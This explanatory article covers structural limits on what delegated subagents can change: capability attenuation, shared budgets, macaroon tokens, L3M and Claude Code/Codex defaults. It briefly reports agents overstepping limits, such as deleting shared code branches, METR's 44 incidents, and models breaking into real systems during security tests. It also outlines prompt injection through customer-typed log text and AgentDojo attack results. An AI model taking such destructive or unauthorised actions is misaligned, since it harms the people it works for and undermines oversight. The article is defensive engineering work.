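# Bounding the side effects of delegated subtasks in multi-step AI agents

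## Delegated subtasks and the side effects they cause

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or calling a web service, the program performs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. People use agents to fix software, run servers and handle customers' accounts. When a task is long, the agent (the parent) often starts other agents, called subagents or children, to do parts of it. A subagent can change files and databases, spend money and write to people, often while nobody is watching. Engineers therefore try to build limits into the surrounding program on what a subagent can change, so that the limits hold even when the model behaves badly. Many of these methods come from databases and operating systems, where engineers have long dealt with programs that fail halfway through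 a job.

### Agents, tool calls and subagents

A language model produces only text, so a wrapper program, called the harness or runtime, has to turn that text into action. As Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracking State Footprints*, the harness searches the model's output for specially marked passages called tool calls. Each gives the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as a database command. The harness checks that the agent has permission, executes the call, and adds the result to the agent's context, which is the accumulated text that the model reads next. Mraz and colleagues base their argument on this division of work: since the model's plans may be wrong, any guarantee has to come from the harness, which is ordinary, deterministic code.

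A side effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own context, such as an edit to a file or a payment. Reading a log normally has no side effects.

Starting a subagent is also a tool call. The parent writes a description of the subtask, the harness starts a second loop with a fresh context, and the child's final report comes back to the parent as the result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary child sees neither the parent's conversation nor the files the parent has already read, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Children can start their own children. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents and 20 running at once, with no cap on the total per session. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has tighter defaults of six open threads and a single layer, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Subagents are no longer unusual. In March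 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, listed documentation on them for seven different products.

### An example: the billing migration

Suppose a company wants to move its billing service to a new database and compensate 300 customers affected by a fault in the old one. It gives both tasks to one agent, which starts three child agents. Child A reads the logs and lists the affected accounts. Child B changes the database and the service's configuration. Child C issues a €20 credit to each customer on the list, €6,000 in all, and emails each of them once about it.

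Child A only reads, but it can still cause harm because child C pays every account that A lists. If A's search is too loose and returns 3,000 accounts, the company gives away €60,000 even though C followed its instructions exactly.

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the usual reasons for a parent to delegate. Independent subtasks finish sooner in parallel, so B can prepare the new database while A searches. Delegation also keeps clutter out of the parent's context. A may read many log lines, but the parent needs only 300 account numbers from them. A child that has not followed the earlier discussion can also review work without inheriting its assumptions. The same guide advises against delegation when each step needs the full output of the one before, or when two agents would edit the same file. By that standard, C should at least not run alongside A, since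 it needs A's list.

Child C cannot issue a credit without access to the payment system, so when the parent delegates the subtask, it also delegates some power to spend. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of authority and responsibility in its definition of delegation. It also lists reversibility, the degree to which a task's effects can be undone, among the properties that should determine how strictly the delegator controls the task.

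### Why nobody watches each child

Delegation keeps the parent's context clean and lets it work in parallel, but both benefits make it harder for the parent to observe its children. A parent with a clean context sees only a summary of the child's work, not the steps, and a parent working in parallel is busy with something else. Claude Code starts children in the background unless the user changes its settings, and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a delegation prompt that instructs the parent to wait for its children "very sparingly" and to review their changes quickly when they return. This advice is sensible for speed, but it makes the parent a poor supervisor.

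A human could approve every action instead, and Claude Code asks for this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the requests and stop paying close attention after enough of them. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But someone who has approved many requests in a row can easily miss the one command that deletes something. Subagents add to the load because the requests now come from several places. OpenAI notes that in Codex, a request can appear from a thread the user isn't looking at.

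Many users stop approving actions in advance. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's study of its own users, in which newcomers let the agent approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and did so in over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They have moved from checking beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong. This seems reasonable for file edits, but it is not much use for child C, because a wrong email has probably reached the customer by the time anyone notices it.

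The research group METR tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44, if someone applied it. METR relies mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose. Detecting a payment in the logs after it is made also does not recover the money.

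### Three kinds of state

The harm from an unwatched mistake depends on what the child changed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's context, which the runtime can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. It also helps to divide the state of the world by who holds it.

| Kind of state | In the billing migration | Who holds it | Can the runtime restore it? |
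|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own context | Child B's record of which tables it has moved | The runtime | Yes, by cutting the text back |
| Recoverable state | Configuration files in a workspace that the runtime has copied | The runtime | Yes, from the copy |
| External effects | 300 credits and 300 emails | The payment provider, the mail servers, the customers | No |

The runtime can restore the first two by putting the old bytes back, because it has the data and controls every write to it. With an external effect, somebody else has the data and may already have acted on it. A payment provider may offer a refund, but a refund is a new transaction that the provider can refuse or charge for. A delivered email is even harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, likewise explains that payments, messages and deletions often cannot literally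 be undone because the agent does not own them.

Truncating the parent's context is easy but can make matters worse. If the runtime returns the parent to a point before child C ran, the emails remain in 300 inboxes but the parent has no record of them, so it may well start C again. A crash can also erase context that the runtime needs to keep. Mraz and colleagues point out that the runtime cannot regenerate this context because the model will not produce the same text twice, so anything the agent had decided but not written down is lost.

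State can also move from one kind to another. Mraz and colleagues class databases as external because other programs read and write them. This becomes true of child B's new database only at the switch-over, when others start using it. Until then, only B uses the database, and a snapshot can restore it completely. Once customers' payments start to arrive there, restoring the same snapshot would erase those payments.

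Existing products also restore less than a runtime could in principle. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind command restores the conversation and undoes edits that the main agent makes with its file-editing tools. It does not undo file changes made by shell commands, and it usually does not undo a subagent's edits. For those, Anthropic refers users to Git, the standard version-control tool. So if child B edits the billing configuration while running in the background, as subagents usually do, rewinding the parent's session leaves B's edits in place.

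### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent may cause side effects. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about how much an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

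Anthropic's internal incident log includes an example of overeagerness. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. One could also call this a misunderstanding, and the two causes do look hard to tell apart. The agent was overeager because it chose the wider reading, on a shared system, for an action it could not undo.

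All four could occur in the billing migration. Child B might finish the move and then delete the old database to clean up. It might mistake the live database for a test copy. The logs that child A reads may contain text that customers typed, and a customer could type an instruction to add more accounts to the list. Misalignment is harder to illustrate. Anthropic wrote in its post on auto mode that it did not currently see misalignment in practice. However, it later assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests, and called the behaviour misaligned because of biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

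Delegation makes overeagerness harder to spot. As Anthropic notes, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a subagent, so everything in it looks authorised. If the parent adds "and remove what is no longer needed" to B's task, B cannot tell that the company never asked for that.

Structural limits are useful because they do not depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves. If child C cannot credit any account more than €20, the cap holds whether C makes a mistake or has been hijacked, though it does not prevent a €20 credit to the wrong person.

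### Where a structure can act

A child can be limited at several points in its run, the earliest being when the parent spawns it. The harness can then fix the child's permission scope, meaning the operations, resources, amounts and times it is allowed. Under the rule of attenuation, a child receives no more authority than its parent holds, and usually less. Child A needs only to read the logs. If the parent waits for A to finish before starting C, it can limit C to the accounts on A's list.

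The harness can check each tool call before executing it. It can also give B a separate copy of the configuration files, so that a half-finished edit does not reach the running service.

A join point is the place in a program where the parent waits for its children to end and collects their results or errors. Without one, C could still be sending emails after the parent has reported that the job failed. The join point is also a natural place to check the child's work, either with a simple count (for example, whether it returned 300 accounts or 3,000) or with an automated reviewer that reads the child's actions.

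Some effects can wait until after the subtask returns. Staging means recording an effect without carrying it out, so C would write its credits and emails to a queue. The commit is the moment when a staged change becomes durable or visible to others. *Cordon* (2026) presents a runtime that keeps local changes in a shadow copy and outgoing actions in an outbox, validates them together, and then releases or discards them. Validating them together can catch problems that separate checks could miss, such as an email announcing a successful move when B's migration failed. Not every effect needs to be staged, and the choice depends largely on whether anyone could undo the effect later.

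After effects are released, the options for undoing them are more limited. Rollback returns recoverable state to what it was before the task or step, so it can restore B's configuration files. The credits and emails allow only compensation, which means taking a new action to offset the old one, such as reversing a credit or sending a second email to apologise. If C crashes after 140 credits and starts again, an idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with each request, lets the payment provider recognise repeats and issue each credit only once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery runtimes for agents, including Cordon, and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

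## Narrowing permissions at each delegation

Child C needs permission to pay out €6,000 in credits and email 300 customers. Its parent may hold much broader permissions, such as a payment key that works for any account and any amount. If the parent passes on that key, only the wording of C's instructions limits C to its 300 customers. The parent can instead give C a smaller set of permissions, which ordinary code enforces. This idea comes from operating systems research of the 1960s. Its central guarantee has a short proof, but the proof depends on conditions that many real services do not meet.

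### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in a 1966 paper on operating systems. A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it. A program can reach only the files for which it holds capabilities. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, traces how Miller later developed the idea and established the principle of least authority, under which a program should hold only the authority its job requires.

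Most programs, by contrast, run with all the rights of the user who started them, whether they need them or not. In 1988 Hardy described what can go wrong. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to write to a file that someone else had named. Under a capability system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

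Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe prompt injection as the same problem with a language model as the deputy. A customer cannot issue credits, but C can, and C may read text that the customer typed. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes to prevent this by computing an agent's authority as the intersection of the capabilities of everyone in its delegation chain. The deputy can then never do more for a caller than the caller could do alone. This works if the less trusted party is in the chain, but the customer isn't. The chain runs from the company to the parent to C, and the customer's text only passes through it, so the intersection still lets C credit any account within C's own scope. Narrowing that scope helps, as long as nobody uses the poisoned text to define it.

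### Why authority cannot grow along a chain

Write Cap(x) for the set of actions that agent x may carry out, where each action includes its details, such as "credit €20 to account 1047". Attenuation requires, for every parent and child:

Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent)

It follows that authority cannot grow along a chain of delegations. Let a₀ be the first agent, a₁ its child, a₂ the child of a₁, and so on. Induction shows that Cap(aₙ) ⊆ Cap(a₀) for every n. For n = 0 the two sets are the same. Now suppose Cap(aₖ) ⊆ Cap(a₀) for some k. The rule gives Cap(aₖ₊₁) ⊆ Cap(aₖ), so Cap(aₖ₊₁) ⊆ Cap(a₀). Each agent in a tree is at the end of exactly one such chain, so the result covers the whole tree.

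The proof assumes that Cap lists everything an agent can do. If the harness grants C "issue credits" but C's machine also stores an administrator's password, the real Cap(C) is much larger than the recorded one. Bhardwaj cites a theorem by Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly that rules out such leaks in a capability-safe programming language, where authority can pass only through references. A command shell on an ordinary computer gives an agent many other ways to gain authority.

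The proof also assumes that the permission sets are fixed. If the company withdraws a permission from the parent after C has started, C may still have it. Tallam's intersection avoids this when the checker recomputes it from unexpired capabilities at every action, but the checker then needs the current state of the whole delegation chain.

Even when both conditions hold, the rule allows Cap(child) = Cap(parent), so a parent can comply while giving C every permission it has. Attenuation sets only an upper limit, and someone still has to choose a narrower scope. It also does not address the harm that several permitted actions can do together, or what a child does with information its parent passes on.

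### Budgets shared between children

A subset check is applied to each child separately, so it doesn't limit the total when children share a quantity such as a budget. Suppose the parent may spend €6,000 and starts two children to share the 300 customers, giving each a limit of €6,000. Each limit is within the parent's, so both pass the check, but together the children can spend €12,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which an agent with permission to buy one item starts two purchasing agents that may each buy one item.

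Quantities need a rule about the sum. If a parent has a limit B, has spent s itself, and has lent b₁ to bₖ to its children, then at all times:

s + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B

If every agent follows this rule, no subtree can spend more than the limit of the agent at its top. The proof is by induction from the leaves up. An agent without children spends at most its own limit. If each child's subtree spends at most bᵢ, the parent's subtree spends at most s + b₁ + … + bₖ, which is at most B.

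The accounting must also survive two children acting at the same moment. Suppose they draw on one shared budget with €20 left in it. Both read the balance, both find €20, and both issue a credit. To prevent this, the ledger has to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible (atomic) step. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of the limit before each operation, which for a credit works like this:

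1. The ledger checks that €20 is available and reserves it, with no gap in which another request could get in.
2. The runtime sends the credit to the payment provider.
3. If the provider confirms, the ledger marks the €20 as spent. If the provider refuses, the money becomes available again.
4. If no answer comes, the ledger keeps the reservation until somebody establishes what happened, because the customer may already have the money.

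The last step also matters when a child ends and returns its unused budget. If a child with €3,000 has 140 confirmed credits, worth €2,800, and one request that timed out, it should return €180 rather than €200, because the timed-out €20 credit may have gone through.

A parent can avoid the shared ledger by allocating €3,000 to each child beforehand. The children then never have to coordinate, but if one turns out to have 160 customers, it runs out of money after 150 while its sibling has €200 to spare. For a job of this size the shared ledger looks better, since one extra lookup takes little time compared with a call to a language model.

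### A scope for child C

With both kinds of rule, the company can write down what C may do:

| Part of the scope | Limit for C |
|---|---|
| Operations | Issue a credit; send an email |
| Accounts | The 300 on the approved list |
| Credits | €20 per account, once; €6,000 in total |
| Emails | One per account; 300 in total |
| Time | One hour from the start |
| Further delegation | Only within what remains of the limits above |

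The €6,000 total equals 300 credits of €20, but it adds protection if A returns too many accounts and the parent approves them, because the per-account limit does not cap the sum. The company set the total before A ran, so A's mistake cannot raise it, and C stops at €6,000. C would still pay the first 300 accounts on a bad list. A limit computed from an agent's output can be wrong if that output is wrong, so it is worth having at least one limit that does not depend on it.

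The list also has to stay the same after approval. A scope can identify it by a hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents, so any later edit breaks the match. Eisenach and colleagues use hashes this way for build scripts, where a human approves the exact bytes and any edit withdraws the approval.

If C starts two children, it can give each of them €3,000, 150 emails and half of the list, with an expiry no later than its own. The halves must not overlap, because the limit of one credit per account also applies across both children. If both held the full list, each could credit the same customer without exceeding its own limits.

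The table does not restrict what the emails say. To restrict that, C would need a fixed template, or someone would have to read the text. The time limit can also stop useful work. If C has emailed 290 customers when the hour ends, the remaining ten must wait until the parent renews the permission, but that mistake is easy to fix.

### Exchanging tokens through a server

C's scope only helps if the payment service enforces it, and the service may belong to another company. The usual way to carry permissions between organisations is OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. An authorisation server issues a token, which lists the permitted scopes and an expiry time, and the service checks the token on each request. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. For C it would work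 as follows:

1. The parent's harness sends the authorisation server the parent's token, proof of C's identity, and the scope that it wants for C.
2. The server checks both identities and decides under its own policy whether to agree.
3. The server issues a new, short-lived token that names the company as the party represented and C as the party acting.
4. The harness starts C with this token alone, and C presents it to the payment service.

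Naming both parties helps a service distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own, which South (2025) says services often cannot do, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation. It also helps when reviewing those actions later, since Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that ordinary logs may record every call without showing which delegation the agent made it under.

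The server is well placed to refuse a wider scope and keep the budget ledger, but the token exchange standard leaves the decision in step 2 to the operator's policy, so attenuation holds only if the operator configures it. South finds that OAuth works well within one organisation while the user is present, but that chains of agents that start other agents lack a clear way to narrow scopes. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that such chains need several nested tokens, and that nobody can change a token's contents after the server issues it.

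A narrow token can also lose its effect at the last step. Agents commonly reach services through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). South noted in October 2025 that MCP did not yet standardise how the tool server identifies itself to the service behind it, so developers wrote their own solutions. If a developer gives the tool server one powerful payment key for all requests, C's token limits C only as far as the tool server, which could then become a confused deputy.

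### Tokens that a holder can narrow offline

Researchers at Google introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting a server. It relies on a keyed hash, written HMAC(key, message), which produces a short code. Nobody can compute a message's code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key.

The payment service keeps a secret key K. It gives the parent a macaroon with an identifier, id, and the code

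t₀ = HMAC(K, id)

The parent wants to add three restrictions: r₁, credits of €20 or less; r₂, only accounts on the approved list; r₃, nothing after 15:00. It uses each code as the key for the next one:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, r₁)
t₂ = HMAC(t₁, r₂)
t₃ = HMAC(t₂, r₃)

The parent then gives C the identifier, the three restrictions and t₃, but not the earlier codes. When C asks for a credit, the payment service starts from K, recomputes the chain over the restrictions that C presents, and compares the result with t₃. If they match, the service checks that the request satisfies all three restrictions.

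C can narrow the token further for its own child by computing t₄ = HMAC(t₃, r₄). It cannot remove r₃, because it would need t₂, which it cannot compute from t₃. If C leaves r₃ off the list, the service's recomputed code no longer matches. Attenuation therefore holds without anyone comparing two scopes, because a request must satisfy every restriction and each new one can only shrink the set of requests that pass.

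Only a holder of K can check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also issue new ones. Biscuits, a later design, avoid this with public-key signatures, where a private key signs and a matching public key only verifies. The issuer signs a first block of permissions containing a fresh public key and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block of restrictions containing another fresh public key, signs it with the private key it received, and passes on the token with only the newest private key. Any service can verify the whole chain with the issuer's public key but cannot issue tokens.

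Neither design can enforce a total budget offline. C can copy its token any number of times, so a restriction such as "€6,000 in total" works only if the payment service keeps a running total. The service can do this for macaroons because all tokens derived from one original carry the same identifier, which lets it add every credit to a single counter. Limiting two grandchildren to €3,000 each requires an additional counter for each of them. Both designs normally produce bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains a copy, so C must not write its token into a log that other agents read.

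### Scopes inside a program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules of a programming language in place of tokens. A developer writes an ordinary Scala program containing a call such as `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is text and `T` is the type of result the program expects. When the program reaches the call, a model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only names that are visible at that point in the program. If the only tools visible to C's code are a function that credits an affected customer and one that emails them, the model cannot write a valid call that deletes a database. If any part of the code fails the check, the compiler rejects all of it, and none of it runs.

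The model's code may contain further agent calls, which the compiler treats in the same way. An inner call can use everything the outer call could use, plus any variables the outer code has created by then. These variables add no authority, since the outer code could build them only from what it already had. But a subagent gets its parent's full scope unless someone places the inner call where fewer names are visible.

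An experimental Scala feature called capture checking also controls how long a permission lasts. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a block of code that has access to files. The model may read a file inside the block and return its text, but the compiler rejects an attempt to return a function that would read files later, because the access would outlive the block. Similarly, C could not leave behind a function that issues credits after C's block has ended.

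To test this against attackers, Zhao and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data agents read, and gave each agent only the capabilities its task needed. Across the four domains, attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. The comparison covers only systems with defences, so it doesn't show how many attacks the models would have resisted without them. Zhao and colleagues consider the remaining successes consistent with a limit they acknowledge, which is that LACUNA does not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

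The approach reduces performance somewhat. On 392 customer-service tasks, the better of two models solved 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which seems generous for a 14-point gap. Code can also get around the checks by looking up functions by name while the program runs or by launching an outside process. Scala's safe mode forbids both, and Zhao and colleagues advise treating the model's code as untrusted when that mode is off.

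### L3M's tree of agents

L3M, a runtime that Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon published on 30 September 2026, applies attenuation to a whole tree of agents. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. Their theorems therefore apply to the code that runs, and a change that breaks a proved property does not compile.

Each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, with entries for network hosts, code branches, mail recipients and so on. An agent cannot modify its own grant. To start a child, a parent requests a grant for it from the runtime. The runtime reads the parent's grant from a central ledger and approves the request only if it lies within that grant. It refuses a wider request rather than trimming it to fit. When the child starts, the runtime creates one unforgeable token for each permission in the child's grant and offers the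 model only the tools that those tokens cover, so a child without network access has no network tool to call.

Each agent has a budget of fuel, counted in model calls, and lends some of it to its children. The runtime rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left, and a child's loan goes back to the parent when the child retires. A proof checked in Lean shows that the sum rule from above holds after one batch of loans, so the children's limits plus whatever the parent still has available come to no more than the parent's original limit. Eisenach and colleagues say that a whole run, with later loans and returns, needs a further proof.

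Eisenach and colleagues also wanted to show that no descendant's grant ever exceeds the grant stored for the root, the agent at the top of the tree. This is the result of the induction above, but it turned out to be false even for the root's own child. Every L3M agent automatically controls certain branches where it keeps its work, and its stored grant does not list them. A child receives access to its parent's branches, and the child's grant does list this access. The root's child therefore has an entry that the root's stored grant lacks. They include a concrete counterexample checked in Lean.

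The child has gained nothing here that its parent could not do. The stored record was just not a complete description of Cap(root). The corrected theorem adds the missing part at every level. Roughly, for a descendant d with ancestors a₀ (the root) to aₙ₋₁:

Grant(d) ⊆ Grant(a₀) ∪ Own(a₀) ∪ … ∪ Own(aₙ₋₁)

Own(x) stands for the branches and mail permissions that x has simply by being x. Such rights are easy to overlook elsewhere too, because most systems give a program some rights that no configuration file lists.

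Grants can also change after a child has started. L3M checks each change against the issuer's permissions, and the issuer may be a grandparent, which can give an agent a permission that the agent's own parent lacks. This can break the rule Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent), although the agent's permissions remain within the root's. The theorem no longer applies if a human widens a grant partway through.

When L3M retires an agent, it retires the whole subtree, starting with the deepest agents, and deletes their grants so that nothing can run under those names again. Retiring C would also stop any helpers that C had started.

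L3M alone would not hold C to €6,000. Its fuel counts model calls, and one call can order any number of credits. Its network permission limits which hosts an agent may contact but not how large a credit it may order. The payment service, or a special-purpose tool in front of it, would still have to check the amounts. The proofs cover only individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together make the system safe, but they have not proved it.

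### Comparing scopes by meaning

L3M can check whether one grant lies within another because each entry is a yes or no, a level on a short scale, or a list of names. Many services describe permissions in words instead. It is not obvious whether "manage customer relations" includes "issue credits", and comparing the two strings does not help. A language model could judge whether it does, but the guarantee would then be no more reliable than that judgment.

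A permission can also become broader when it is translated from one system to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then turns it into a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail server correctly accepts the credential, and the agent can write to anyone. This breaks Zhou and Zhang's condition that the policy must permit every effect the credentials and checks allow, described in the policy's own terms. Software can test the condition if the policy and the tool descriptions use a restricted logical language, the descriptions include every possible effect, and nothing can act without passing the checks.

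The second requirement is hard to keep meeting. A tool may start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same, which makes its existing description wrong. Macaroons avoid the need to compare scopes, but the service still has to interpret each restriction as the parent intended.

### Who chooses the scope

In practice, the parent's model may pick C's limits. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that select a token's permissions by how well their meaning matches the task description. They note that this selection may depend on a model, while the cryptography only ensures that later holders cannot expand it. If the parent's model decides that C needs to issue credits of any size to any customer, a macaroon passes that mistake down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that triggers no safety filter, so small misunderstandings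 of intent spread down a long chain unchallenged. An overly broad scope can spread in the same way.

The permissions a subtask needs also depend on the plan. C could take email addresses from A's list or look them up in the full customer database. A tool that computes the exact permissions for the second plan will correctly include access to the database, even though the job doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest comparing plans by the authority they need before granting anything. When an agent has to explore before it can plan, they suggest first granting permission for limited exploration, then requiring a separate request for more. The billing migration already works this way, because A reads the logs before anyone has to define C's scope.

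The company can also take the choice away from the model by writing a fixed template for a "child that issues credits", with only the list of accounts left to fill in. Templates work for recurring jobs but are less practical for new kinds of tasks.

### Revocation takes time

Suppose someone notices after ten minutes that A's list is wrong. Macaroons, Biscuits and many OAuth tokens stay valid until they expire unless the service checks a list of cancelled tokens. If C issues ten credits a minute, a five-minute delay in stopping it allows 50 more credits, worth €1,000, and up to 50 more emails. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage, but C then has to renew its token more often and stops if the server that renews it is down.

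Ibrahim and Li keep delegations in a central graph and check each request against it, so a withdrawal can take effect at the next request, but every action depends on the graph. In Zhou and Zhang's system, VERA, an agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of delegations still authorises it. This is useful if two parents rely on the same helper, but cancelling one parent's delegation may not stop the helper.

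Even immediate revocation only prevents new requests. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling C's credential does not cancel a credit C has already submitted, or reveal whether a payment went through if the request timed out.

### Scopes that are too coarse or too tight

A payment provider may offer just two scopes, "read payments" and "write payments". No token can then limit C to €20 per account, so C must get either "write payments" or nothing. The usual remedy is to keep the provider's key away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request against the user's permission, and makes the call itself. C would get a single tool that credits one listed account with exactly €20. The intermediary has to be correct, since it now holds the provider's key.

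Tight scopes also limit what an agent can get done. Eisenach and colleagues measured this effect on 37 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, with Claude Opus 5 as the model. L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks within three attempts when the agent had a shell, which can run any command. The figure fell to 27.0% when they removed the shell and left only tools whose effects the runtime could undo or whose reach was limited by a token. They describe this as keeping about two thirds of what the shell delivers, but the number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. Both comparisons are rough because there were so few tasks, and the system had not yet been tuned. Still, a narrow scope is much easier to justify for C, whose job takes two operations, than for B, which may need commands that nobody thought to list before the migration began.

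## What subagents inherit by default in current coding agents

Writing out a scope like C's takes effort, and many users let an agent delegate without one, so the child's powers depend on the product's defaults. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes strict defaults in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. OpenDev originally planned changes by switching the main agent into a restricted mode, which the agent sometimes failed to leave. It now assigns planning to a child that has no tool for editing code. The model running a child sees descriptions of only the tools that child is permitted to use. A child defined without a list of permitted tools gets a fixed set of safe ones. In Claude Code and Codex, a child starts with roughly its parent's powers, and someone has to remove the ones it doesn't need.

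### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Both products change often. The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026, which covers versions up to 2.1.319. The Codex column follows OpenAI's documentation from June 2026.

| Setting | Claude Code, autumn 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The main conversation's tools, minus a short list | The parent's tool servers and skills, unless the child's file sets others |
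| Permission mode | The main conversation's; the child's file can change it only in some modes | The parent's, including changes made during the session |
| Sandbox | The child's file has no sandbox setting | The parent's; the child's file can set read-only |
| Approval requests | Appear in the main session with the child's name | Appear with the child's thread label; the action fails if nobody can answer |
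| Layers of children | 3 | 1 |
| Children at once | 20 running | 6 open threads |
| Who starts a child | Claude, when a task fits, or the user | The user, by asking for one |

Claude Code removes a few tools from subagents, such as the one for asking the user a question, but this does little to limit side effects. Subagents that run in the background lose more built-in tools, though they keep the shell, file editing and every tool from an MCP server.

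A child can have a tool that the main conversation lacks, because the child's definition file may connect it to an extra MCP server. The company could use this to connect only C to the payment service, so that the parent could issue credits only by starting C. Strictly speaking, this breaks attenuation unless the power to start C counts as part of the parent's authority.

A sandbox is an operating-system-enforced limit on what an agent's commands can touch. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates it from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. In May 2026, Codex's default sandbox on a user's own machine let commands write only inside the workspace and gave them no network access. Under these defaults, child B could edit the billing configuration but would need approval to reach a database on another machine. Codex also made the workspace's `.codex` folder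 read-only. Projects define custom agents there, so this stops a sandboxed child from loosening the settings of children that start later.

Claude Code can exceed its limit of 20 running subagents because it does not check the limit when a finished subagent resumes. Sessions with a setting called ultracode are exempt from the limit. Codex restricts delegation more tightly by allowing only a single layer of subagents. OpenAI warns that allowing more layers can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation.

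The last row may already be out of date for Codex. A blog post from late June, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), describes a new "proactive" mode in which Codex may start subagents without being asked. Vaughan says the caps and the inherited sandbox still apply in that mode.

### When the parent's mode overrides the child's

A permission mode in Claude Code determines which actions need the user's approval. The default mode requires approval for edits, `acceptEdits` allows file edits without it, and `bypassPermissions` allows nearly everything. In `auto` mode, a separate model evaluates the actions. A subagent's definition file can specify a mode, but if the main conversation runs in `acceptEdits`, `bypassPermissions` or `auto`, Claude Code ignores that setting and runs the subagent in the main conversation's mode.

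Suppose the company's file for child A specifies the default mode, so that A must ask before it edits anything. Someone then switches the main session to `acceptEdits` because B has many configuration files to change. Now A can edit files without asking too. A's stricter setting stops applying when the rest of the session becomes more permissive, which is when it would be most useful.

When the main conversation is in default mode, a child's own mode applies, which can also make the child more permissive than its parent. For example, a child set to `acceptEdits` can edit files without asking, while its parent still has to ask. Since version 2.1.267, Claude Code does not let a child move to `bypassPermissions` this way. When the main conversation is in plan mode, which is for planning changes before making them, ordinary children stay in plan mode whatever their files specify.

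Codex similarly reapplies any sandbox and approval choices the user has made during the session when it starts a subagent, even if the subagent's file sets different defaults. If a user grants full access to get one blocked command through and forgets to withdraw it, a custom agent marked read-only would also start with full access, so the read-only setting is not a dependable limit.

These rules suit a user who has chosen a permissive mode and doesn't want each child to ask for permission again. They are also mostly consistent with attenuation, which allows a child to have every permission its parent has. But they make the permission mode a poor way to give one child fewer permissions than its parent.

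### Approvals that apply to the whole session

Permission granted to a child can also extend to its parent. When a background child in Claude Code needs permission, the request appears in the main session. The user can allow that one call or give a lasting answer, such as permission for the rest of the session. Anthropic states that a lasting answer applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

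If B asks to run a database command and the user allows it for the session, the parent and any other child with a shell can then run that command without asking. The request had B's name on it, so the user may reasonably have thought the approval applied only to B. To limit the permission to B, the user has to approve each call separately, which brings back the repeated prompts that people stop reading.

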